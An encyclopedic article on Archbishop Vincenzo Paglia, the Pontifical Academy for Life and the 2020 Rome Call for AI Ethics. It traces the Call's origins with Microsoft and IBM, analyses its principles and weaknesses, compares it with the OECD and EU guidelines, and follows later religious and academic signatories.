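# Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia and the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics

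## Paglia, the Academy for Life and the first talks with Microsoft and IBM, 2016–2019

Vincenzo Paglia (born 1945) is an Italian Catholic archbishop who served from 2016 to 2025 as president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory and research body on bioethics. In that post he sponsored the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister were the first to sign it, on 28 February 2020. Other companies, universities and religious leaders have signed since. The Call is voluntary, and no court or regulator enforces it.

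The Academy had spent most of its history on embryos, reproductive medicine and the care of the dying. It came to AI through Paglia's habits as a negotiator, a change in its membership rules, a papal letter, and contacts with Microsoft and IBM in 2018 and 2019.

### A mediator at the Academy

As a student in 1968, Paglia co-founded the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay association in Rome that works with the poor and mediates in conflicts. After Yugoslavia broke up, he worked in the Balkans with other leaders of the community. He was the first priest to enter Albania after its elections of spring 1991, and he negotiated the reopening of the seminary and the return of the cathedral to the Church. He also mediated between Serbs and Kosovans and helped to broker an agreement on education. Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, once called him "the pope's Kissinger". From 2004 to 2009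 he chaired the Italian bishops' commission for ecumenism and dialogue, which deals with other churches and faiths. Most of this work involved getting people who disagreed about fundamentals to agree on something limited, and he took a similar approach to running the Academy.

Pope Francis appointed Paglia to lead the Academy for Life on 15 August 2016 and approved new statutes for it two months later. Until then, members had served for life and had signed a promise to defend life in accordance with Church teaching. The new statutes ended the terms of all 172 members, introduced renewable five-year terms and dropped the promise. Religion was no longer a bar to membership, but members still had to uphold the value of life and human dignity as interpreted by the magisterium, the Church's official teaching.

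In June 2017 Francis named 45 ordinary members from 27 countries, only 13 of whom had served before. The newcomers included a rabbi from Argentina and Nigel Biggar, an Oxford theologian who had once suggested that abortion might be permissible in the first eighteen weeks of pregnancy. Some of Paglia's most vocal critics lost their seats. Paglia answered complaints about the non-Catholics by arguing that agreement across different viewpoints gave the Academy credibility in wider society. By January 2019 the Academy had 151 members of all ranks, including physicians, natural scientists, theologians and a Nobel laureate in medicine, according to its chancellor, Renzo Pegoraro (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father*, 2019).

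The Academy advises the pope and does not teach in his name. Pegoraro quoted the statute's description of its task as "of a prevalently scientific nature". Its documents, even those the pope welcomes, are not part of the magisterium, the teaching that the Church expects Catholics to accept and that includes papal encyclicals. A Vatican News article reprinted by the Catholic Business Journal said that the Rome Call is outside the pope's magisterium, unlike *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from early 2025. The Academy's views have nonetheless shaped the Church's positions on stem-cell research, gene editing and cloning, as Kahn (2020) pointed out in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*. The lack of formal authority probably helped Paglia, since a software company or a rabbi could sign an Academy text without accepting Catholic doctrine.

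### From bioethics to robots

John Paul II founded the Academy on 11 February 1994 at the suggestion of the geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, in response to advances in biomedicine. According to Pegoraro, its early subjects included genetics, the human embryo, disability, aging and palliative care. By 2019 it also had working groups on robotics and AI, neuroscience, and genetic engineering.

Francis (2019) endorsed this shift in *Humana Communitas* ("The Human Community"), a letter to Paglia for the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary that widened what the Academy was supposed to mean by "life". Presenting the letter on 15 January 2019, Paglia described life as "the whole human family in the fabric of its bonds" rather than an abstract concept. On that reading, the Academy's field includes inequality and any technology that changes how people live together.

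Francis singled out the "emerging and convergent" technologies (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science), which increasingly work together and act on the body. Paglia saw two dangers in them, a reduced picture of what a human being is and, worse in his view, the replacement of the human altogether. He also took from the letter that the Academy should observe the technology closely before working out criteria for judging it, rather than start with ready-made answers drawn from a theory.

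Other bodies had already issued opinions on robots or AI. Laura Palazzani, a legal philosopher and Academy member who spoke at the same press conference, listed those issued in 2017 and 2018 by a UNESCO commission, a European Commission advisory group and Italy's national bioethics committee. The problems she drew from them included the physical safety of people near robots, psychological dependence on machines, unequal access, and how to divide responsibility among the designer, builder, seller and user.

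The Academy approached the subject through medicine at its general assembly of 25–27 February 2019, which included a workshop called "Roboethics: Humans, machines and health". Carlo Casalone, a Jesuit and former cardiologist who helped to organize the workshop, talked to The Catholic Register (2019) about its aims. The article gave the example of devices that turn brain waves into commands for an artificial limb, which are both treatments and robots.

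More than 400 people attended, and the speakers disagreed widely. Giangravè (2019), in *Enthusiasm, Anxiety Percolate at Vatican Conference on Robotics and AI*, reported that the Italian roboticist Roberto Cingolani thought robots might be a "new species", while the Swiss engineer Aude Billard compared them to washing machines, useful for work that people would rather not do. Emmanuel Agius, a moral theologian from Malta, denied that a robot could be a moral agent, because its choices result from its programming. Several speakers concluded that responsibility must stay with the people who build and program the machines, according to The Catholic Register's *Robotics needs ethical guidelines, speakers say at Vatican meeting* (2019).

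Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, who builds androids and has made one in his own likeness, gave a talk that Paglia still cited years later. Ishiguro told the workshop that the final aim of human evolution was immortality, which people would reach by replacing flesh and bone with inorganic material. He argued that something might happen to the Earth or the Sun that would force people to live in space, where organic bodies are badly suited to survive. In the BBC report *How Pope Francis could shape the future of robotics*, Copestake put the change 10,000 years away, whereas Giangravè quoted Ishiguro asking what would happen in 100,000 years.

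Paglia's retelling is more alarming than either version. He has since said that Ishiguro called present-day humanity the last organic generation, with a synthetic one to come next. The reports from 2019 describe speculation about the very distant future, so "generation" is best read as Paglia's shortening of the timescale. His statement published by the Holy See Press Office (2023) confirms that Ishiguro gave the talk at the assembly on robotics.

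At the time he called the idea "a terrible dream" and told Copestake that body and soul cannot be divided. In his opening speech he had asked for a new alliance of humanism and technology and warned against selling the soul, even for the immortality of the body. Ishiguro did not regard the Vatican as hostile. He told SIR (*Robotics. Hiroshi Ishiguro*, 2019) that Honda had once asked the Vatican whether it was acceptable to build a humanoid robot and was told, "Why not?"

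### How Microsoft and IBM came in

Microsoft was already talking to the Academy when the roboticists met in Rome. Its first contact was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral theology and the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He had left an engineering degree a year before finishing it to join the order. The Washington Post (2024) reported that a senior Microsoft representative in Italy attended a speech Benanti gave on AI ethics in 2018, and that the two began to meet regularly. They then brought in Paglia, who wanted to take the Academy beyond its core subjects. Benanti also told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the magazine America, that Microsoft had first reached out to him.

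Paglia's account starts later, with a visit he received in Rome in 2019. He told Rociola (2024), of the newspaper *La Repubblica*, that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, came to find out whether the Church could support the company's work. According to Paglia, Smith said that Microsoft had some 50,000 engineers at its headquarters and that none of them had a clear idea where the machine's action stopped and the human's began. Paglia described the man who approached him to Allaire (2025), of Vatican News, as "the successor of Bill Gates". The description is imprecise, since Smith was Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, not its chief executive.

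The remark about the engineers comes from Paglia's recollection five years later. Testimony from the week of the visit supports a request for help, though in vaguer terms. The editor of L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper, was in the room and wrote in its *Lettere dal direttore* (2019) that Paglia had invited Smith. He noticed something close to fear in how Smith described machines that could make decisions, and concluded that Smith was asking for help and looking for an authoritative "human voice". The accounts are broadly consistent if Microsoft's people sought out Benanti, Paglia then invited Smith, and Smith arrived with a question.

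Smith and Paglia met Francis for half an hour on 13 February 2019 in the lobby of the pope's residence. They discussed AI in the service of the common good and the gap between rich and poor in access to digital technology. They also told him about a prize that Microsoft and the Academy would sponsor for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. America (2019) reported that candidates had to complete their doctorates between 1 September 2018 and 30 October 2019. The winner would receive 6,000 euros, a trip to Microsoft's headquarters and an invitation to present the thesis at the Academy's next assembly, in February 2020. The runner-up would receive 4,000 euros. These sums were small for Microsoft, but the prize gave the two institutions a joint project and a date by which to meet again. The Associated Press (2019) reported on the day of the audience that the Academy had already chosen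 AI as the theme of the 2020 assembly.

Paglia told Allaire that the idea of a charter followed during 2019. McCormick (2020) reports in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* that Microsoft, which later signed the charter, hosted representatives of the Academy and gave them feedback while they were drafting it.

IBM appears later in the public record. Its executive vice president, John Kelly, said that Vatican officials met the company at a research center in the United States in September 2019 and were worried about AI displacing jobs. He traced the initiative to concerns Francis had raised more than a year before the signing. In *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM*, a Reuters story in The Business Standard, Kelly said the pope's main questions were whether AI would be available to everyone or would widen the division between haves and have-nots.

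Paglia, by contrast, told Rociola that Francis began to care about AI through Smith's visit and the Call that came out of it. Kelly's account fits the dates better, at least on the pope's general worry about technology, because the Vatican had published *Humana Communitas* four weeks before Smith arrived.

### What each side stood to gain

Both companies sold AI services and the cloud computing on which customers run them, and Kahn described these as a key source of revenue for each. That business depends on customers and governments trusting the technology. At the signing, Kelly predicted that society would trust AI more once people saw companies building it on a foundation of ethics, according to the official release (Rome Call for AI Ethics, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, 2020). IBM (2024) dates its own Principles for Trust and Transparency to 2018, so the company came to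 the talks with a public position that a Vatican endorsement could strengthen. In the week of the signing, IBM also announced a deal with Bambino Gesù, the Holy See's children's hospital in Rome, to speed up the diagnosis and treatment of brain tumors. The timing is not evidence of a bargain, but the deal shows that IBM had business as well as ethics to discuss in Rome.

Smith's reasons had more to do with law. In *La tecnologia ha bisogno dell’alleanza tra etica, politica e diritto* (2019), an interview he gave L'Osservatore Romano on the day he met the pope, he used facial recognition as his example. The technology can reunite families or threaten privacy and free expression. He did not want a commercial race to the bottom that forced companies to choose between social responsibility and market success, and he argued that the only protection against it was a minimum standard backed by the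 rule of law. A company that turns down some sales on principle has an obvious interest in rules that hold its competitors to the same restraint.

The Washington Post added a diplomatic motive. Smith, who had built one of the world's most sophisticated lobbying operations, saw the Vatican as an institution that, like Microsoft's products, crosses national borders. The Post also judged that Microsoft's continued success depended on curbing negative perceptions of AI. That judgment fits 2024, after the company had invested heavily in AI, better than 2019.

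According to the Post, AI gave the Church a chance to reassert moral authority damaged by its handling of clerical sexual abuse. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* quotes a similar view, that technology executives repair a poor reputation by appearing to take ethics seriously, while the Church regains some influence. These incentives don't make either side's concern insincere, but they meant that both had something to gain from a public signature, whatever the text required.

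### Benanti, Paglia and the word "algorethics"

Benanti did more than make the introduction. *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* (Dobush, 2019) reproduced Smith's tweet about the Vatican visit, which tagged Benanti alongside Paglia and the Academy. Benanti had also spoken as a member of the Academy at the press conference in January 2019. He argued that engineers had never built these machines to compete with people, and that the greatest danger lay in ignorance of the technology and in leaving decisions about it to a ruling class unprepared to make them.

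Benanti is also more likely than Paglia to have coined the project's best-known word, "algorethics", which means an ethics of algorithms that designers build into an AI system from the start. The Post described Benanti as "credited with coining" it, but Vatican News wrote in 2025 that Paglia had introduced the word as a counterpoint to "algocracy", rule by algorithms that their makers no longer control.

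Dated texts narrow the question of who coined "algor-ethics" but don't settle it. Neither Paglia nor Benanti used the word in his published remarks of January 2019, but remarks from one press conference are weak evidence. The pope had adopted it by 28 February 2020. *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says* (Arocho Esteves, 2020) reports that his message to the Academy's assembly that day presented "algor-ethics" as a bridge by which principles could enter digital technology. The two attributions are compatible if Benanti coined the term and Paglia, as the Academy's president and public voice, popularized it, with "algocracy" as its opposite. This is the most probable reading, because the ethics of technology was Benanti's academic subject and Paglia came to it through him.

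## The Rome Call of February 2020: what the text says and asks

The Academy gave its general assembly of 26–28 February 2020 the title "RenAIssance. For a Human-centric Artificial Intelligence", according to the Rome Call's *Speeches* page. For two days members heard talks on AI in medicine, ethics and law. One speaker, Sandra Alexander, taught ethics to mostly Muslim students at the American University in Dubai. She told Catholic News Agency that many faiths share a moral vocabulary that includes human dignity and community. The Rome Call relies on much the same idea.

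Most members had not seen the text when the assembly opened, because it was under embargo until the Friday. In *2020 General Assembly of the Pontifical Academy For Life Opening Address*, Paglia (2020) told them that some of their colleagues had helped write it, but that it was "not an official text of the Academy". He had proposed and endorsed it, and had sent it to the Secretariat of State, the Vatican's central government office, for approval. He added that the Academy had not asked Microsoft or IBM for money and was "not marrying or sponsoring anyone".

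The signing took place on 28 February in an auditorium near St Peter's. According to the Rome Call's official release, Paglia, Smith and Kelly signed alongside Qu Dongyu, director-general of the FAO, and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation.

Kahn also listed David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, as a signatory, and left out Pisano. This is probably a mistake. The release lists Sassoli only as an attendee, and Paglia had announced him two days earlier as a guest at the ceremony. Sassoli did give a statement of support.

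Francis was ill, so Paglia read out his speech. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Pope Francis (2020) called the new technologies "a gift from God" but spent more time on who controls them. He wrote that algorithms extract data from people's digital traces, often without their knowledge, and that a few companies come to know everything about users who know nothing about them. He said such tools are not neutral because they shape how people think and what they value. He thought trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough, and wanted "intermediate social bodies" that could speak for users and educators. He ended by supporting the signatories and describing the Call as an important step.

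### Ethics, education and rights

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has an introduction, three parts and a closing list of six principles. God, Scripture and the Church do not appear in it. Most of its moral language comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), the political scientist Patrick Roberts considered this language an advantage because people of different religious and ethical traditions can accept it. The clearest sign of Francis's influence is the phrase "common home" for the Earth, which he used in the subtitle of his 2015 encyclical on the environment.

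The ethics part sets three requirements that technology must meet to count as progress. It must include every human being and discriminate against no one. It must have the good of humanity and of each person at its heart. It must also protect the planet, including through the use of AI for sustainable food systems, an interest of the FAO. The text then adds two rules, that people must be aware when they are dealing with a machine and that nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable. The first rule is the easiest in the document to check, since anyone can see whether a company has labeled its chatbot.

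The education part reads mostly as advice to governments and schools. The Rome Call calls for curricula that combine the humanities, science and technology, and for equal access to them. It suggests remote working and technical aids for people with disabilities. It also says the elderly should have lifelong learning and access to offline services during the digital transition, which matters when booking a doctor's appointment requires a smartphone. Microsoft and IBM can supply tools for some of this, but they cannot overhaul a school curriculum, and the text does not divide the work among the signatories.

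The rights part contains the Call's most developed idea, the "duty of explanation". People should be able to learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision and the purpose of the system that made it. Roberts used the example of an algorithm that judges a passenger to be a risk and bars her from a flight without giving a reason. Under a duty of explanation, she would learn which facts counted against her, perhaps a name similar to someone else's, and whether the system was looking for terrorists or for people with an infection. The Call does not include a right to appeal. The duty itself is only a proposal, since the Call says it would be essential "to consider some form of" it.

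The Rome Call is firmer about regulation. It asks for new forms of regulation for technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights, and gives facial recognition as its example.

### Algorethics as a way of designing

The section on rights ends with algorethics, the method meant to unify the rest of the text, which the Call equates with ethics by design. In his speech at the signing, published in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, Paglia (2020) contrasted this with regulating a product once it is "built and in the box", when, he argued, appeals to ethical principles are almost useless. He wanted ethics to be applied from the choice of which projects to invest in through research, design, production, distribution and use.

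With ethics by design, for example, a team building a credit-scoring system for banks decides before writing any code whether a machine should score applicants at all, which data to leave out, how large a gap between men and women to tolerate, and who will answer complaints. Without it, engineers build the system first, someone then discovers that it turns down too many women, and the supplier advises banks to use it with care.

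That is a sensible way to build software, but the Call has no procedure for it. It does not list documents a developer must produce or tests a system must pass before release, and it gives no one the power to stop a project. It also creates none of the intermediate bodies Francis asked for on the same day.

### Six principles in two wordings

The six principles exist in two versions. The signatories signed the longer one, which closes the 2020 text. The shorter one is on the Rome Call website's *The call* page. A booklet from the Pontifical Academy for Life prints a nearly identical short list after the full text, so the short version is a summary and not an amendment, although the two differ in substance.

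| Principle | Text signed in 2020 | Summary on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | AI systems must be understandable to all |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit, express themselves and develop | Systems must not discriminate, because all people have equal dignity |
| Responsibility (on the website, "Accountability") | Those who design and deploy AI must act with responsibility and transparency | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
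| Impartiality | No one should create bias or act on it, so as to safeguard fairness and dignity | AI systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | AI systems must be able to work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy |

The largest change is to transparency. The signed version requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, while the website requires them to be understandable to all. A system is explainable if somebody, possibly a specialist with the right tools, can explain how it reached a result, but it is understandable to all only if an ordinary person can follow that explanation. On a generous reading, the largest AI models of 2020 arguably met the signed version's requirement, but none came close to meeting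 the website's.

The signatories' promise also changes. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics, as the six principles define it, while on the website the signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. A company that builds an opaque system would break the website's promise but perhaps not the 2020 one, since it could still promote explainable AI in general.

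Paglia was already giving the stronger reading two days before the signing, when he told the assembly that all signatories would commit to the six principles in designing, developing and using their systems. On the day itself, Smith similarly told McCormick that by signing, Microsoft affirmed its commitment to develop and deploy AI with a clear focus on ethical issues. The signed text is still the fairer standard for the first signatories. Anyone who judges them by the website's wording should note that it is more demanding than the document they signed.

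### A police face search

Facial recognition is a good test of the principles because it is the only high-risk technology the Rome Call names. Suppose police have a security camera picture of a suspect. Their software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares them with those of a million stored photographs, and returns the closest matches with a similarity score for each. An officer then decides whom to question.

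Transparency would require an explanation of why the software picked out a particular man. It did so because his numbers were close to the suspect's. The Call gives no way to tell whether this explanation is enough, or whether it is owed to the officer, the court or the man himself. The duty of explanation would also usefully require the police to disclose what they use the searches for.

Under the principle of inclusion, everyone should benefit from the system. That is hard to apply when the public gets the benefits and the people in the database bear the burdens. Impartiality is easier to apply, because it means the software should not mistake members of one ethnic group for suspects more often than members of another. But the Rome Call gives no figure for an acceptable difference in error rates, and a system with no difference could still track everyone who attends a demonstration.

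Of the Call's principles, reliability most needs a numerical standard. Even facial recognition software that wrongly matches two different faces only once in 100,000 comparisons will produce about ten false matches, on average, when it searches a million photographs. Whether such a system is "able to work reliably" depends on what the police do with the list of matches, and the Call sets no threshold for errors and has no rule against arresting someone on a match alone.

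If an officer arrests the wrong man, the principle of responsibility covers both the company that designed the software and the force that deployed it, but it does not settle which of them owes him compensation. Security would mean protecting the photographs from theft. On privacy, both versions protect "users", and the users of a police system are the police. As worded, the principle does not cover the people whose faces the system scans. That omission is almost certainly unintended, and the ethics part does protect human beings in general.

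A police force and its critics could therefore cite the same six principles for and against buying such a system, and the text provides no way to settle the disagreement.

### What IBM and Microsoft did in June 2020

Both companies had to take a position within four months. On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM (2020) wrote to two senators and three members of the House of Representatives. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reports that the company told them it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed the use of any technology, its own or other vendors', for mass surveillance or racial profiling. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*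 cites an Axios report that IBM would continue to support existing clients.

Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software for a year on 10 June, and Smith followed for Microsoft on 11 June. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, quotes his pledge not to sell the technology to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". Microsoft gave up little business at the time, since Smith also said that it was not supplying any US police department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). The effect on policing was also limited, because many US forces bought their software from less well-known companies such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, as a Georgetown University researcher pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *In wake of George Floyd’s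 death, IBM gets out* (2020).

These decisions fit the Call, and Microsoft's demand for a law fits it closely, but there is little reason to think that the Call caused them. Microsoft had been asking for federal rules since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020), and Amazon acted in the same week although it had not signed the Call. When IBM returned to the subject in a letter to Congress the following March, Padilla (2021), its vice president for government affairs, tied the company's proposals to the deaths of Floyd and other Black Americans and did not mention the Call. At most, having signed the Call made it a little more awkward for Microsoft and IBM to do nothing.

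### Compared with the OECD and EU texts

Several other sets of AI guidelines already existed when the Call was published. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. A month later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles. Like the Call, neither text is legally binding, so the three can be fairly compared as voluntary documents.

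Like the Call, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers fairness, transparency, security, accountability and the natural environment, and requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It goes further than the Call in cases like that of the barred passenger, because it says that people harmed by a system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. It also says that developers and operators should keep data and decisions traceable so that someone can investigate afterward. The Call mentions traceability only as a benefit that explanations would bring.

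The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists the expert group's seven requirements, which include human oversight, a fallback plan for failures, auditing, and redress for people harmed. None of these is among the Call's six principles. Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission* reports that, on facial recognition, the group asked for clearly defined conditions for automated identification and a distinction between targeted and mass surveillance. That distinction would force the police to say whether their search was targeted or mass surveillance, though it would not decide the case.

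The three documents also differ in whom they address. The OECD wrote one set of principles for everyone who builds or operates AI and a separate set of recommendations for governments. Forty-two countries adopted the text, including the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. The EU guidelines are for anyone who develops, uses or is affected by AI, but their checklist is mainly for developers and deployers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains. The Call addresses a software company, a UN agency and a government in one text, and rarely separates their tasks.

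The Call is weakest on follow-up. Its text sets no date for a review and requires no reports. The EU group, by contrast, turned its requirements into a list of questions and invited organizations to try it out. More than 300 had expressed interest by June 2019, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), and a revised checklist came out in July 2020. Because the checklist is a self-assessment, a company can still overrate itself, but it has to answer specific questions. The OECD told one of its committees to report on implementation after five years. The committee did, and the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, adding among other things that people should be able to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

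### What was distinctive

Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, bioethicists at ETH Zurich, provide a way to judge how much of the Call was new. They wrote *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020) for the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. For it, they collected 116 AI ethics documents that companies, universities, governments and charities had issued up to February 2020, and counted how many touched on each of eleven themes. One document came from the Vatican, but they do not name it, so it may or may not be the Rome Call.

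Transparency appeared in 101 of the documents, justice and fairness in 97, avoiding harm (which includes security) in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74. Those five themes cover all the Call's principles except reliability, which has no category of its own in the review. The Call's list of six principles was therefore very typical for early 2020.

The rest of the text was less typical. Dignity and sustainability each appeared in only 20 documents and solidarity in 10, and the Call includes all three. The counts record whether a document mentions a theme, not how seriously it treats it, but the Call does more than mention dignity and the environment in passing. However, these rarer themes appear mostly in the three parts rather than in the list of principles, which mentions dignity briefly under impartiality and omits sustainability and solidarity. A signatory that commits only to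 the six principles is therefore committing to the part of the Call that is most like other documents.

Kelly told McCormick that the Rome Call was the first Vatican document he knew of that gave guidelines for a technology, and the first that the Vatican had invited a big technology company to sign.

### Vagueness and cost

Kahn predicted on the day of the signing that critics would find the Call vague, impractical and lacking in enforcement, as they had found earlier charters. He pointed out that some of the most effective algorithms are very hard to interpret, and that some researchers feared a strict rule on explainability would delay useful systems in medicine. Researchers also disagreed about how to measure reliability. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, told McCormick that perhaps nobody would disagree with the basic idea of transparency, but people might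 mean very different things by it.

Kahn also noted that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police how customers used AI on its cloud services. Microsoft had recently won a large cloud contract with the Pentagon. The Call applies to those who "design and deploy" AI, and a cloud provider can argue that it does neither.

In the official release, Paglia called the signing of the Call "a starting point" and said that joining would affect companies' costs and how they develop and distribute their products. He had told the assembly that signatories should be willing to examine their own practices critically and bear the costs of their commitment. He had also described the text as a summary, "essentially a list of issues for scientific study", which the Academy wanted universities to take up.

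Paglia's argument that the text is a starting point is reasonable. A text that a software company, a UN agency and an archbishop can all sign will be general, and he wanted many more signatures. His argument about costs is weaker, because he gave no figure or example and nothing in the text obliges a company to spend money or give up a sale. The charge of vagueness is fair for most of the six principles, but less so for the duty of explanation and the rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. Both are specific enough to build on.

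Ienca and Vayena warn of a more serious danger, that companies will promote voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. The Call's request for regulation and Smith's lobbying for a law on facial recognition are evidence against reading the Call that way. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a theologian, attended the signing as a member of the Academy. In AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he wrote that someone still had to spell out the principles and work out how they could influence companies, especially where they hindered innovation and productivity.

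## Who signed the Rome Call, and what signing requires, 2021–2026

At least one university joined the Call in its first year. Sapienza University of Rome's *Sapienza joins Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) announced that the rector would formally join on 30 October, with Paglia present. On 26 February 2021, two days before the first anniversary, Paglia said that the "family" of signatories had grown and that a dialogue with the monotheistic religions was under way.

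FAO (2021) published his remarks with statements from other founding signatories. Smith valued the Call for promoting a respectful conversation about AI and society. Dario Gil, then IBM's director of research, listed IBM's central governance framework, risk assessments, training and open-source tools. He did not say which of these IBM would have lacked without the Call.

### The RenAIssance Foundation

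Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021, at Paglia's request, to promote the Call and support the Academy's work on new technologies. The news came out in May, in ANSA's *Vatican sets up AI foundation* (2021). The Foundation describes itself as a non-profit with "public canonical juridical personality", meaning it is a legal entity under Church law. It is also an "instrumental entity" of the Academy and has its seat there. Paglia presided over both. Benanti became the Foundation's scientific director, and Andrea Ciucci, a priest from Milan who already coordinated the Academy's office, became its secretary general.

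The RenAIssance Foundation lists fundraising among its aims, but its description of itself names no donors. Its *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, names none either. The report asks readers for donations but gives no budget. Paglia told the Academy in 2020 that it had not asked Microsoft or IBM for money, but the report contains no similar assurance about the Foundation. An organization that recruits rich companies to an ethical code should say whether those companies also fund it.

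### Universities

IBM, the Academy and the University of Notre Dame organized the Foundation's largest academic event, a summit at the university in Indiana on 26–27 October 2022. A technology ethics lab that Notre Dame runs with IBM hosted it. The Mission Report records more than 130 participants from 40 institutions, 28 of them universities. Eight universities signed: Notre Dame and Florida in the United States, Navarra and Schiller International in Spain, SWPS in Warsaw, the Catholic University of Croatia, Chuo in Tokyo, and Johannesburg.

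The Pontifical Academy for Life and its partners scheduled a lecture by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi immediately before the signing at the summit. His subject was ethics-based auditing, which means checking an AI system's behavior against stated ethical principles. The organizers therefore knew of a method for testing whether signatories kept to the Call.

Heads of public and private universities in Latin America signed the Rome Call on 21 September 2023, after meeting Francis in the Vatican. The Call asks for courses that combine the humanities with science and technology. Universities can teach such courses, so what signing requires of them is fairly clear, and clearer than what it requires of a software company.

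### Jewish and Muslim signatories

Paglia's dialogue with other religions led to a joint signing in the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed for the Jewish side. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed for its president, Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates. The Forum brings together Islamic scholars under the patronage of the Emirati foreign minister. It organized the event with the Chief Rabbinate's interfaith commission and the Foundation. Both the Forum and the commission had official standing in their own countries, so their signatures carried more weight than those of individual clerics but were also more diplomatic.

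The RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023), the release from that day, argued that technology was changing societies so deeply that the three religions should offer guidance together. The Rome Call mentions no religion, but each side gave its own reasons for supporting it. Weisz said that Judaism has a blessing for human wisdom and that AI deserves it, but that creativity without moral guidance would put humanity in existential danger. Abdallah bin Bayyah, in a video message, quoted the Quran's prayer for more knowledge and said that religions and laws should make new technology respect human dignity.

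In his keynote, Benanti described the technical difficulty in algorethics. Algorithms work on numerical values and ethics deals with moral ones, so someone has to create a language that turns moral values into something a machine can compute. He added that in any relationship between person and machine, the person is the one who holds values.

Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, used asylum as an example when he said it was "not acceptable" that a decision about someone's life and future "be entrusted to an algorithm". This is stricter than the Call, whose duty of explanation would give a refugee the reasons for a computer's decision but would not stop the computer from making it.

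The Foundation's study center took up the same subject in April 2023 with its first paper, by Simona Bonini Baldini, on how governments use AI to manage migration. It planned a second paper based on interviews with bodies such as Germany's refugee office and the watchdog AlgorithmWatch.

### Cisco, Canterbury and Hiroshima

Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, signed on 24 April 2024. In the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Paglia said the task now was to combine the company's existing commitment with the Call's principles. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed on 30 April. According to Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics*, he did so on behalf of the Church of England and said advances in AI could not be "the sole property of its developers".

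Paglia had announced that Eastern religions would sign the Call in Japan in July 2023, but the signing took place a year late, in Hiroshima on 9–10 July 2024. The Academy organized it with its partners from 2023 and Religions for Peace Japan, a multifaith body. According to *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), a Holy See Press Office release from the first day, Hiroshima was chosen because no other city shows so powerfully what destructive technology can do. The program included testimony from an atomic bomb survivor and a wreath-laying at the cenotaph before the ceremony.

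The Holy See Press Office's second-day release reported eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen countries. It named Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the Eastern traditions. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) also lists Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism.

Both releases also called the Rome Call "representative of most people on the planet", because 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religion and leaders from all the major religions had signed. That does not follow, since several of these religions have no central authority that could sign for all their followers. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) more modestly described the signatories as "sect leaders". The signatures do show that people from very different traditions can accept the text.

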